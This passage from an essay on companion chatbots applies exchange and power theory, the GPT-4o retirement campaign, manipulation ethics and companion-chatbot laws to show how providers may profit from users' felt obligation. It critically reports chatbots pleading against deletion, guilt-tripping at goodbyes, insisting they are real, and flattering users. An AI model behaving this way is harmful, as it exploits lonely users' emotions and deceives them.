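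| Who can end it, and at what cost? | Either side, often at great cost | Either side, at little cost to the provider and a varying cost to the user |
| What does each side know about the other? | A good deal, despite some secrets | The provider may hold years of conversations, while the user knows little about the provider |
| Who makes the giver answer for the receiver's welfare? | The wider family and community, unevenly | Owners and regulators, who also have other concerns |

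The sociologist Blau (1964) explained in *Exchange and Power in Social Life* that neighbours can enforce fair dealing without a contract. A neighbour may stop lending tools to someone who keeps borrowing them but never does him a favour. He also grows less friendly and tells others on the street, who become reluctant to help the borrower too. A chatbot user who takes thousands of free answers and never pays faces none of these penalties, and the provider probably never expected her to pay.

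Blau also explained why a bank loan seldom makes people feel personally obliged. The interest already pays the banker for his money and risk. If he lends without adequate security, the borrower does owe him something more, because the banker has trusted that borrower in particular. A provider that offers the same free plan to everybody shows no such trust, which may be another reason users don't feel much in its debt.

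The two relationships also differ in how much each side can learn about the other. Relatives keep secrets, as the Kenyan women did, but they can often see one another's houses, animals and habits. Earp and colleagues point out that a romantic chatbot can collect intimate details of a user's emotional life while the user has little idea what happens to the data. When Yun and colleagues showed participants the profiles that the chatbot Day had built of them and the aims behind its conversations, some felt more in control and others were disenchanted.

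Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about someone from doing caring things for them. A nurse washes and feeds patients because it is her job, and would probably stop if the hospital stopped paying her. She may grow fond of them, but their care does not depend on it. Patients usually understand this arrangement and benefit from it. A company can likewise benefit people without caring about them. The problem arises when users think a companion chatbot is helping them for their own sake, and so assume it will keep helping if the provider's plans change.

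### How unreturned help becomes power

Help can also give the helper power. Blau argued that a person can gain superiority over others by giving them more than they can adequately repay. The recipients may feel obliged, as guests do when they cannot match a chief's feast, or they may have come to need the help and fear losing it. Those who depend on the help do as the supplier wishes unless they can offer something the supplier needs, find another supplier, take the help by force or do without.

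A free user has little to offer that would change a provider's decisions. She can't compel the provider to keep a service running, at least not alone. But she may be able to use a competitor's chatbot or manage without one. The provider's power over her therefore depends largely on how good those two options are.

The American sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, stated a general rule:

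power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks as that thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. B likewise has power over A to the extent that A depends on B. The stronger party's advantage is the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance that one side could overcome in the other, so it can exist unnoticed until the stronger side demands something the weaker side dislikes.

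Emerson gave no exact way to calculate dependence, but Blau related it to the gap between what a person gets now and the next best alternative. A translator might use a free chatbot that is worth 40 dollars a month to her when a free rival is worth 38. If the provider introduces ads, she will leave once they bother her by more than 2 dollars' worth a month. A widower also values his free companion chatbot at 40 dollars a month, but he has told no other app his stories about his wife, so the next best is worth only 5 to him. He will put up with changes that bother him by up to 35 dollars' worth a month. The provider has far more power over him than over her, although losing either of them would hardly affect it.

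In the five-step claim, dependence follows from debt and repayment. Blau and Emerson offer a different order, in which people first come to depend on the help and then accept worse terms because they don't want to lose it. People don't need to feel indebted for this to happen. Since the experiments found only weak signs that people feel indebted to machines, this second route seems more likely for chatbots.

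In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius use Emerson's theory to explain emotional dependence. They note that, as the theory predicts, Replika users valued the chatbot's support more when they had nobody else to rely on. They also suggest that people in a weaker position are more inclined to imagine the other side's point of view, which may be one reason some users worry about their chatbot's needs.

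Campos-Castillo and colleagues treat the chatbot as the user's partner in the exchange. But a persona with no welfare of its own has no use for power, so the provider belongs in A's place in Emerson's equation. On the user's side, the theory has so far explained only what researchers had already observed. To test it, they would need to count a user's alternatives and then predict how much she would tolerate. If she accepts ads because she doesn't mind them, her acceptance is not evidence of the provider's power.

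### A patron, an employer or a library?

Kinship is only one possible comparison, and three others share more with a chatbot provider.

A patron gives his clients land, protection or jobs, and expects loyalty, labour or votes in return. Like a chatbot provider, he controls something they can't easily replace. But he knows his clients and may personally ask any of them for a favour, which a provider rarely does. He also needs them to feel obliged to him, because otherwise they might support his rival. A provider can make money from users who feel no loyalty to it.

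A large employer is a better match in one respect. Blau noted that a small employer may need a particular worker as much as the worker needs the job, whereas a large one depends on its workforce but can replace any one member of it. Similarly, a company with a billion users would suffer if they all left but can disregard almost any one of them. Users who want to change the company's decisions therefore have to act together, as workers at a large employer do.

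But a job usually comes with a contract that states the wage, and losing it can mean losing a home. Most people who lost access to a chatbot would be only briefly inconvenienced.

For these people, a public library is a closer comparison. Readers pay nothing at the desk, feel no need to give the librarian a present, and use another branch if theirs is shut. Taxes cover the cost, much as subscribers and advertisers cover the cost of a free chatbot. But a library has a different purpose. It answers to a public body for serving its readers, and it does not sell advertising beside the page or urge readers not to leave.

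So the best comparison depends on the user, though neither the translator nor the widower is much like a member of a kin group. The translator is like a library reader who sees advertisements. The widower is more like an employee in a town with one large employer, except that he would lose companionship instead of wages.

### When the provider changes or ends the help

These comparisons lead to different expectations about what happens when free help stops. People who only felt indebted might be sad to lose a benefactor, but would have little reason to accuse it of anything. People who had come to depend on the help would be likely to protest, especially if they thought nothing could replace it. A caring relative who had to stop helping would try to prepare the recipient.

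In 2023 Replika's provider removed erotic role-play from the app. According to research cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), many users were distraught, and some equated the change with their companion's death. Earp and colleagues describe it as a change in the rules of the relationship, because a companion that had acted as both carer and lover now acted only as a carer. A provider can change every user's companion in a single update, whereas people who grow cold toward their lovers do so one at a time.

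Soulmate, another companion app, shut down altogether. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Banks, which found that some users saw the loss as a technical deletion, while others experienced it as the loss or death of a person. Unlike Replika's users, they had no altered companion to complain about or get used to, and there was no service left for the company to restore to its earlier state.

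The best-documented case concerns an assistant, GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wu reports that OpenAI asked the old model to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. One Japanese user, quoted in translation in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), said that GPT-4o had been "like a friend of my heart" and that they had cried all morning. An English-speaking user complained instead that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

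*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts how users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which one the user had selected. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

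Wu analysed 61,846 public posts from the campaign. People said they wanted to keep the model because they valued the relationship or way of working they had developed with it, found the replacements inadequate, or thought OpenAI's decisions unreasonable. They also made specific demands about how the company should manage its models. None of this was based on a debt to OpenAI, and if anything, the campaigners thought the company owed them something.

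Blau's explanation for this is that people come to expect a reward they receive regularly, and then its removal feels like a punishment. An employee does not regard each month's salary as a present, but is still hurt by being fired. GPT-4o may have begun as a pleasant surprise and become an ordinary part of the day within weeks. Its users would then have experienced its removal as a loss, whether or not they had felt grateful for it.

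The campaign also resembles one of Emerson's remedies for unequal power, in which the weaker parties form a coalition so that the stronger one can't turn from one to another. This worked in August 2025, at least for paying users, but failed the following February. Emerson's theory could explain the difference if OpenAI had less to lose by then, but the number of posts doesn't show how many subscribers were ready to cancel. Wu's sample also includes only people who used the hashtag, so it leaves out the many users who may have changed models without noticing.

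Wu argues that another model is a real alternative only if people can transfer what they have built up with the old one. There were plenty of other chatbots in 2025, but counting them would have greatly underestimated how much people depended on one model if they could not take their companion or their habits with them. These people had good reason to complain rather than leave, or, in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, to choose "voice" over "exit".

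In some ways, OpenAI handled the retirement poorly by the standard of a caring relative. Two weeks is a short time to prepare someone who talks to a model every night, and Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly hoped GPT-4o would die soon. But that person objected that the model was insufficiently aligned, meaning it did not behave as its makers should want. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o because the update flattered users, and the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

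The company may therefore have taken the model away partly for users' own good. Relatives sometimes do this too, as when a daughter takes her father's car keys. But he can argue with her, and she will probably have to drive him to the shops.

The campaign's success in August worried some observers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the users' protests limit the provider's power but also result from the tuning that made them dependent. The provider might keep a harmful model running if it listened only to the most attached users, but if it ignored them it would be exercising the power they complained about.

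### In defence of the company

There is a good case that companies can be better givers than families. A chatbot is available at three in the morning, and Earp and colleagues note that it can't suffer from the exhaustion that makes human carers less sympathetic. They also note that people sometimes find its replies at least as empathetic as a person's. If a drought ruins two osotua partners at once, neither can help the other, but a company can answer a whole district on the same day.

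Getting help from a company also spares people much of what the Kenyan women were trying to avoid. A woman with 180 shillings could ask a chatbot how to invest them without her relatives hearing about it. The provider would have that information, but it is unlikely to ask her for school fees. If she disliked the answer, she could close the app and her family could not shame her for it, whereas an osotua tie is supposed to be impossible to end.

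Some people have families they cannot safely turn to. Campos-Castillo and colleagues cite a survey of sexual and gender minority youth in which transgender and nonbinary respondents were more likely than other respondents to have talked to a chatbot as a friend for several days or longer. They connect this with resource substitution, the theory that a source of help benefits people most when they have few others. Telling a teenager whose parents have rejected them that kin give better help would be useless, and possibly cruel.

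Defenders of families can reply that some of a chatbot's advantages make its help mean less. A brother who drives through the night to help his sister shows that he values her above his sleep, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing and would help anyone. Earp and colleagues also worry that people who get used to a chatbot's endless patience may judge human carers more harshly. But someone who needs to know whether a child's fever is dangerous wants a correct answer, and may not care whether the helper gave anything up to provide it.

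Combining resource substitution with Emerson's rule raises the more serious difficulty. A chatbot's provider has the most power over the people who benefit most from it because they have nobody else. They would lose the most if the provider raised its prices, changed the persona or closed, and they are the least able to do without the chatbot while they look for something better.

Campos-Castillo and colleagues propose that chatbots should help such users find other support, for example by teaching them how to make friends or referring them to local groups. Good parents similarly raise children who can manage without them. But a company that earns money from continued use would be more likely to lose each user it helped in this way.

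## When is profiting from a felt obligation exploitation, and what do the rules say?

A company can have power over people and profit from them without wronging them. A village's only baker has some power over everyone who wants bread, but doesn't wrong anyone by selling it at the usual price. Whether a provider exploits users who feel they owe its chatbot something depends on how that feeling arose and how the provider uses it.

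### Taking unfair advantage

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Most philosophers add that the exploiter must gain something, which separates exploitation from mere abuse. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out in 1996 that the victim does not have to end up worse off. Suppose someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would rather pay than die, so the sale leaves her better off than no sale would, though worse off than a sale at a fair price.

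John Locke suggested in 1661 that a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with plenty, as long as people could afford it, because that was what corn cost there. But he thought it would be unjust to demand 5,000 pounds for an anchor from the captain of a ship in distress if anchors normally sold for 100. The merchant charges everyone in town the same price, while the anchor seller takes advantage of one man's emergency. A chatbot subscription at a published price is like the corn, but a provider that identified its loneliest users and charged them more, or pleaded only with them, would be more like the anchor seller.

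A free chatbot has no price to judge, so if its provider exploits anyone, the unfairness probably lies in how it obtains people's time, data or loyalty. In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) defined exploiting a person as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, whether or not the terms are fair. He held that exploitation is not unjust by definition, although people usually think it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. On his account, a company that used a widower's loneliness to keep him talking would be exploiting him even if he paid nothing and enjoyed every conversation.

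Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can exploit a person unintentionally. This matters for chatbots because training can make a companion chatbot act needy without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the many American women who became schoolteachers when law and medicine were closed to them. Society gained excellent teachers and may have exploited these women without meaning to. An exploiter can also lose overall. If a chatbot's pleas not to leave drive away more users than they keep, the provider may still have exploited those who stayed out of pity.

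### Misusing a person's judgement

Unlike exploitation, which concerns what the provider gets, manipulation concerns how the provider gets it. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, latest major revision March 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum in a 2019 paper, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits a model that has learned which sentences keep lonely people talking, since users cannot see what it has learned. It fits guilt trips badly, because people usually notice when someone is trying to make them feel guilty.

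Others define manipulation as trickery, which includes getting someone to feel an emotion that the situation does not warrant. A guilt trip counts because it produces more guilt than the person deserves to feel. In 1980, Robert Goodin proposed asking whether the influence is deceptive and whether it goes against what the person would presumably want.

A third group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that refusing would be upsetting. The patient knows what is happening but finds it awkward to resist. A companion chatbot that sends sulky messages when its user wants to go to bed puts the user in much the same position.

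The definitions also differ on what the manipulator has to know. Claudia Mills thought that manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad, while others ask only whether the reasons are bad. If a chatbot pleads with users because its training happened to reward pleading, perhaps nobody has manipulated them on Mills's view. But the users' guilt is just as misplaced, and once an audit has shown the company what its chatbot does, the company can no longer say it didn't know.

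Favours are harder to classify. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* listed, as a form of manipulation, doing someone a small favour before making a request so that she "feels obligated to comply". Dennis Regan's accomplice did this when he bought students a soft drink and then sold them raffle tickets. The current version lists nagging instead. Leaving favours out is defensible, since the students really had received a drink and wanting to repay it is not irrational.

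### A test in four parts

These definitions suggest a test for when a provider wrongly profits from a felt obligation:

1. The user feels obliged to the chatbot, out of debt or a duty of care.
2. The feeling rests on a false belief, or on a need that the provider manufactured.
3. The provider gains from what the user does as a result.
4. The user would reject the influence on reflection, knowing how it worked.

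The second condition comes from the idea of trickery and excludes honest favours. The third comes from the definition of exploitation. The fourth is close to Goodin's second question, and under it, people who enjoy feeling needed and would knowingly choose a needy companion don't count as exploited. Flattery and cliffhangers don't meet the first condition, so if they are wrong, it is for another reason.

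| Case | Felt obligation? | False belief or manufactured need? | Gain to the provider? | Would the user reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free assistant explains a tax letter and makes no appeal | Seldom | No | Yes, from data or advertising | There is no appeal to reject |
| The assistant politely asks for feedback | Slight, if any | No | Yes, but little | Probably not |
| A companion says that it is lonely | For some users | Yes, if it has no feelings | Yes, from longer use | It depends on the user |
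| A companion begs a user not to delete the app | For some users | Yes, if it has no feelings | Yes, if she stays | Probably |

The free assistant's provider clearly does not profit from a sense of obligation, though it might still treat people unfairly, for instance by making the terms on which it uses their data hard to find. The request for feedback is harmless unless it comes with a false claim. If the assistant said it had stayed up all night working on the letter, it would be inventing a sacrifice, and sacrifice is what most reliably makes people feel indebted.

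When a companion chatbot says it is lonely, the case is difficult to classify without knowing how the user takes it. A man might enjoy writing a companion character who keeps a remote lighthouse and longs for visitors. A woman might cancel a weekend with her sister because her companion says it can't bear to be alone. Both companions might produce the same sentence, but only the woman is likely to feel misused when she thinks about it later. A provider could ask users by leaving such behaviour off until they turn it on.

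A plea against deletion is worse because it comes after the user has made up her mind. An app may reasonably warn her that deletion will permanently erase her conversations, because that is true and might change her decision. If the app begs for its life, it adds a claim about suffering that the provider has no good grounds to make. In one of the farewell experiments, people who read a plea for care said they would be much more likely to abandon the app than people who read a neutral reply, which suggests that most would reject this kind of influence.

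The test does not measure how serious a wrong is. A plea can meet all four conditions whether it takes forty seconds of someone's time or costs her a year of subscription fees.

### Care that cannot be returned

In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) object to companion apps like Replika, even when they deceive nobody, because they invite people to invest emotion where reciprocity is "structurally impossible". Care between people, they argue, grows out of shared vulnerability. A woman who nurses a sick friend knows what it is like to be ill and may need nursing one day. A language model has no body and no needs, so it cannot take part in such a relationship, however kind its words are. Users offer sincere care and receive a simulation, which the company uses to sell upgrades. Monti and colleagues call this a subtle form of dehumanisation that harms the user's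 dignity.

The three researchers, from philosophy, human-computer interaction and law, each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. One asked for a friendly selfie and got a blurred romantic one and a suggestion to upgrade. Another repeatedly told the companion it was a bot, but the companion insisted it was real.

The most revealing entries come from a researcher who understood the software and did not enjoy it. Their AI companion kept getting confused and apologising, and its avatar looked despondent. The researcher began to feel sorry for it and eventually bought it some jeans because they felt bad about not having dressed it. Another time, the researcher told a partner that dinner could wait "just a minute", and was still watching for the next message half an hour later.

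The sample is small and unusual, since all three researchers were studying the app critically and sometimes tried to provoke it with extreme opinions. Replika has also changed since 2023. The journals show that an informed adult can feel responsible for a chatbot, but not how many people do. Buying the jeans meets the first three conditions of the test fairly well, since the company created both the underdressed avatar and the shop. Whether it meets the fourth is uncertain, because the researchers describe the sympathy as unexpected and somewhat positive, and do not mention regretting the purchase.

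Caring for someone who cannot reciprocate is not always degrading. People tend the graves of relatives who can never thank them, and nobody thinks less of them. It would be different if the cemetery made the dead seem to ask for flowers and then sold the flowers to visitors. The wrong therefore seems to lie more in soliciting care and profiting from it than in the fact that the care cannot be returned.

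Monti and colleagues also fear that people who get used to companions will come to expect too little of friendship and love. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum called preferences that shrink to fit what is available "adaptive". If users' preferences adapt in this way, the fourth condition of the test will become less reliable, because people will approve on reflection of things they would once have rejected. Monti and colleagues did not follow anyone long enough to find out whether this happens.

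### Software, stories and real benefits

If manipulation can work by pressure, a user's knowledge that a companion is artificial weakens the charge of manipulation but does not refute it. Defenders of companion apps can point out that most adult users know they are talking to software, and in the farewell experiments, people who received a plea for care typically left within a minute. But the patient with the disappointed doctor was not deceived either, and the researcher who bought the jeans found that knowing what something is does not always stop people from responding to it.

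Fiction offers a better defence. Readers weep for invented characters, and nobody accuses the novelist of fraud. In J. M. Barrie's play *Peter Pan*, Peter asks the audience to clap if they believe in fairies, to save the dying Tinker Bell. Her need is manufactured, and some of the children believe in it completely. But the theatre has already sold its tickets, the clapping takes a few seconds, and Tinker Bell recovers. Parents would object if she fell ill again every evening until their child opened an app. Companion users who write their own characters and enjoy the drama are close to a theatre audience, but those who lie awake worrying about a companion are not.

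Monti and colleagues accept that companions may also comfort lonely or marginalised people and let others practise conversation in relative safety. These benefits do not settle whether a provider exploits its users, since the hiker in the desert benefited too, but they do affect what anyone should do about it. Wertheimer distinguished whether exploitation is wrong from whether outsiders should intervene. If a law against overpriced water kept the seller at home, the hiker would die. Banning companions could similarly take comfort away from people who have little else, whereas banning only the pleas would leave that comfort in place. The wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative goodbyes in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, which suggests that a chatbot can be supportive without them.

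### What if the companion's needs are real?

The argument so far has assumed that a chatbot's needs are not real. Earp and colleagues say only that AI systems probably lack conscious experience, and Anthropic considers it highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in October the company announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban covers only extreme cases and does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research.

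If a model could suffer, a user who felt a duty toward it might be right. But a duty to avoid cruelty is much narrower than a duty to provide company, just as a duty not to kick a stray dog does not include a duty to adopt it. Anthropic's rule does not require anyone to keep talking to Claude, let alone pay for it.

A companion's claim to be lonely would also be poor evidence that it is. The same model can play a lonely character for one user and a cheerful one for the next, depending on its instructions. If the provider optimised the model for engagement, training may have reinforced such claims because they kept people online. Any real suffering might have little to do with what the character claimed to feel.

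Suppose, however, that a companion really did suffer whenever its user left. Its provider would then be charging people to relieve suffering it had created, like a pet shop that starves the puppies in its window so that passers-by will buy them. The passers-by would be right to feel pity, and the shop's conduct would be worse because the suffering was real. The second condition of the test therefore includes manufactured needs as well as false beliefs.

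Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That danger could be real whether or not models have welfare, so it cannot settle whether they do. In an August 2025 essay, Suleyman argued that companies should build AI that does not claim to have feelings such as guilt or jealousy. People who think a model might have welfare could also support that rule, since false reports of suffering would make genuine ones harder to recognise.

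### What the law covers

Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, but most of the rules in force do not directly address claims of need.

| Rule | In force from | Claims of need | Guilt at parting | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | No | No | Only through reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No | No | Only through break reminders for minors |
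| New York's law on minors | 1 January 2027 | Yes, for under-18s | Yes, for under-18s, if the reply appeals to emotion | Indirectly, through the features it bans |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Only if manipulative and likely to cause significant harm | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | 12 December 2007 | Yes, if about the trader's job or livelihood | Only if it amounts to an unfair practice | Not by name |
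| China's measures on human-like AI (provisions from the 2025 draft) | 15 July 2026 | Only as an "emotional trap" | Yes, if it obstructs leaving | Yes |

The legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) presented the bill as a response to "emotional manipulation risks". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), is narrower. Operators must tell people that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least 1,000 dollars. These rules do not prevent a companion chatbot from telling an adult every night that it is miserable without her, as long as she knows it is artificial.

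New York's companion law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), protects adults as well as children but requires little more. Users must see a notice that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (required at most once a day) and every three hours if they continue. The law mentions unprompted emotional questions only in its definition of an AI companion and does not restrict them.

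The state's new law on minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, including output suggesting that a chatbot is alive or has human emotions, output implying that it has a personal relationship with the user, emotional appeals, flattery, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. A chatbot also may not use personal information that a young user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. The law covers general assistants as well as companions, with exceptions for narrow business uses. The attorney general can seek up to 25,000 dollars per violation and make a company give up its profits.

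These limits apply to all users until the operator has verified that they are adults, and a user's own word is not enough. Verified adults lose the protection, so a lonely 60-year-old can still receive pleas that are legally considered unsafe for minors.

Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) describes the law as forbidding chatbots to build emotional dependency. The law's text never uses that phrase, and it seems to leave a gap. A companion chatbot that begged a teenager not to go would almost certainly break the law, but one that promised to tell her one more thing might not, since the promise makes no appeal to emotion. In the experiment on goodbyes, that promise kept people chatting more than twice as long as the plea did. The law bans output that increases engagement only if it overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

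Critics also object to the law's breadth. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, who said that several categories were broadly worded or undefined and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot tutor that praises a pupil's essay might be encouraging her or flattering her. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the state's Business Council argued that the bill would effectively cut minors off from essential tools.

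California relies more on inspection. Levy reports that under legislation signed in September 2026, developers must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to independent audits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package also limits chatbot sessions. Auditors could catch a chatbot's promise of one more thing if they looked for it, even if no legislator had thought to ban it.

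The European Union has no specific law on AI companions, but two general ones may apply. Article 5 of its AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. A companion that occasionally pleaded with users not to leave would hardly meet these conditions. One that isolated a disabled user from her family might. However, if the model had learned this behaviour by accident, its provider could argue that it had not manipulated anyone on purpose.

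The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive comes close to addressing felt obligation. It always prohibits traders from telling a consumer that their job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she does not buy. The ban applies even when the claim is true, so it is stricter than the four-part test. The directive's list of banned practices does not mention a chatbot persona that says it will be lonely if she cancels, so a court would have to decide whether that was undue influence, which the directive defines as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, even a decision to keep using a service can count as a transaction, so free chatbots are not automatically exempt.

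China's rules address dependence most directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It also banned "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companionship services had to be easy to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go. On a plain reading, that last rule covers both the plea for care and the promise of one more thing.

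Monti and colleagues think that human rights law, which focuses on matters such as privacy and discrimination, does not address the harm they describe. They prefer the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and requires its parties to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity. Its explanatory notes warn against making AI seem human in ways that interfere with dignity. But this standard is harder to apply than a ban on a particular sentence, because a judge would have to decide, for example, whether a woman who enjoys looking after her Replika has suffered an injury she does not notice.

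Regulators can also use ordinary consumer law. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites the dating company Match Group, which had sent people messages hinting at romantic interest to get them to return or subscribe. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and makes cancelling easier. Levy reports that eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. If such cases succeed, they may protect adults whom the newer laws do not cover.

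### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is for AI companions not to claim to have needs. The best evidence that such restraint might help comes from trials by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in which a model's style changed how attached people became over four weeks. Those trials varied relationship-seeking as a whole, so they cannot show how much claims of need contribute. An easy test would be to give two groups the same warm companion, except that one group's version would never say it was lonely or hurt.

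Neutral goodbyes have more direct support, since people in the farewell experiment left soonest after a friendly one. A rule that banned only the plea for care would still allow the promise of one more thing, which is a stronger influence. Nobody has shown that neutral goodbyes make people less dependent over several months. But users are unlikely to miss anything they would lose, so the case for neutral goodbyes does not need to be overwhelming.

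Reminders that a chatbot is not human are the most common legal remedy, but there is little reason to expect much from them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told WSKG (2025) that a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for an AI. That may be true for someone who has begun to think of it as a person. But several people who felt guilty toward their AI companions already knew that the companions were artificial, and they would have learned nothing new from a notice. A three-hour reminder would also reach only the heaviest users, since average use in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab was only minutes a day.

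Chatbots can also encourage people to turn to other people. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbots had suggested this were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, but those people may already have been more willing to do so. According to Monti and colleagues, the mental health chatbot Wysa follows stricter rules than Replika and offers access to human therapists, but does not always connect people with one in time.

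A randomised trial could show whether such prompts work by counting the calls and visits people actually made. It would also need to test different wording. A suggestion to ring home might help a homesick student but could put a teenager with violent parents in danger, so the chatbot would first have to ask whom the user trusts.
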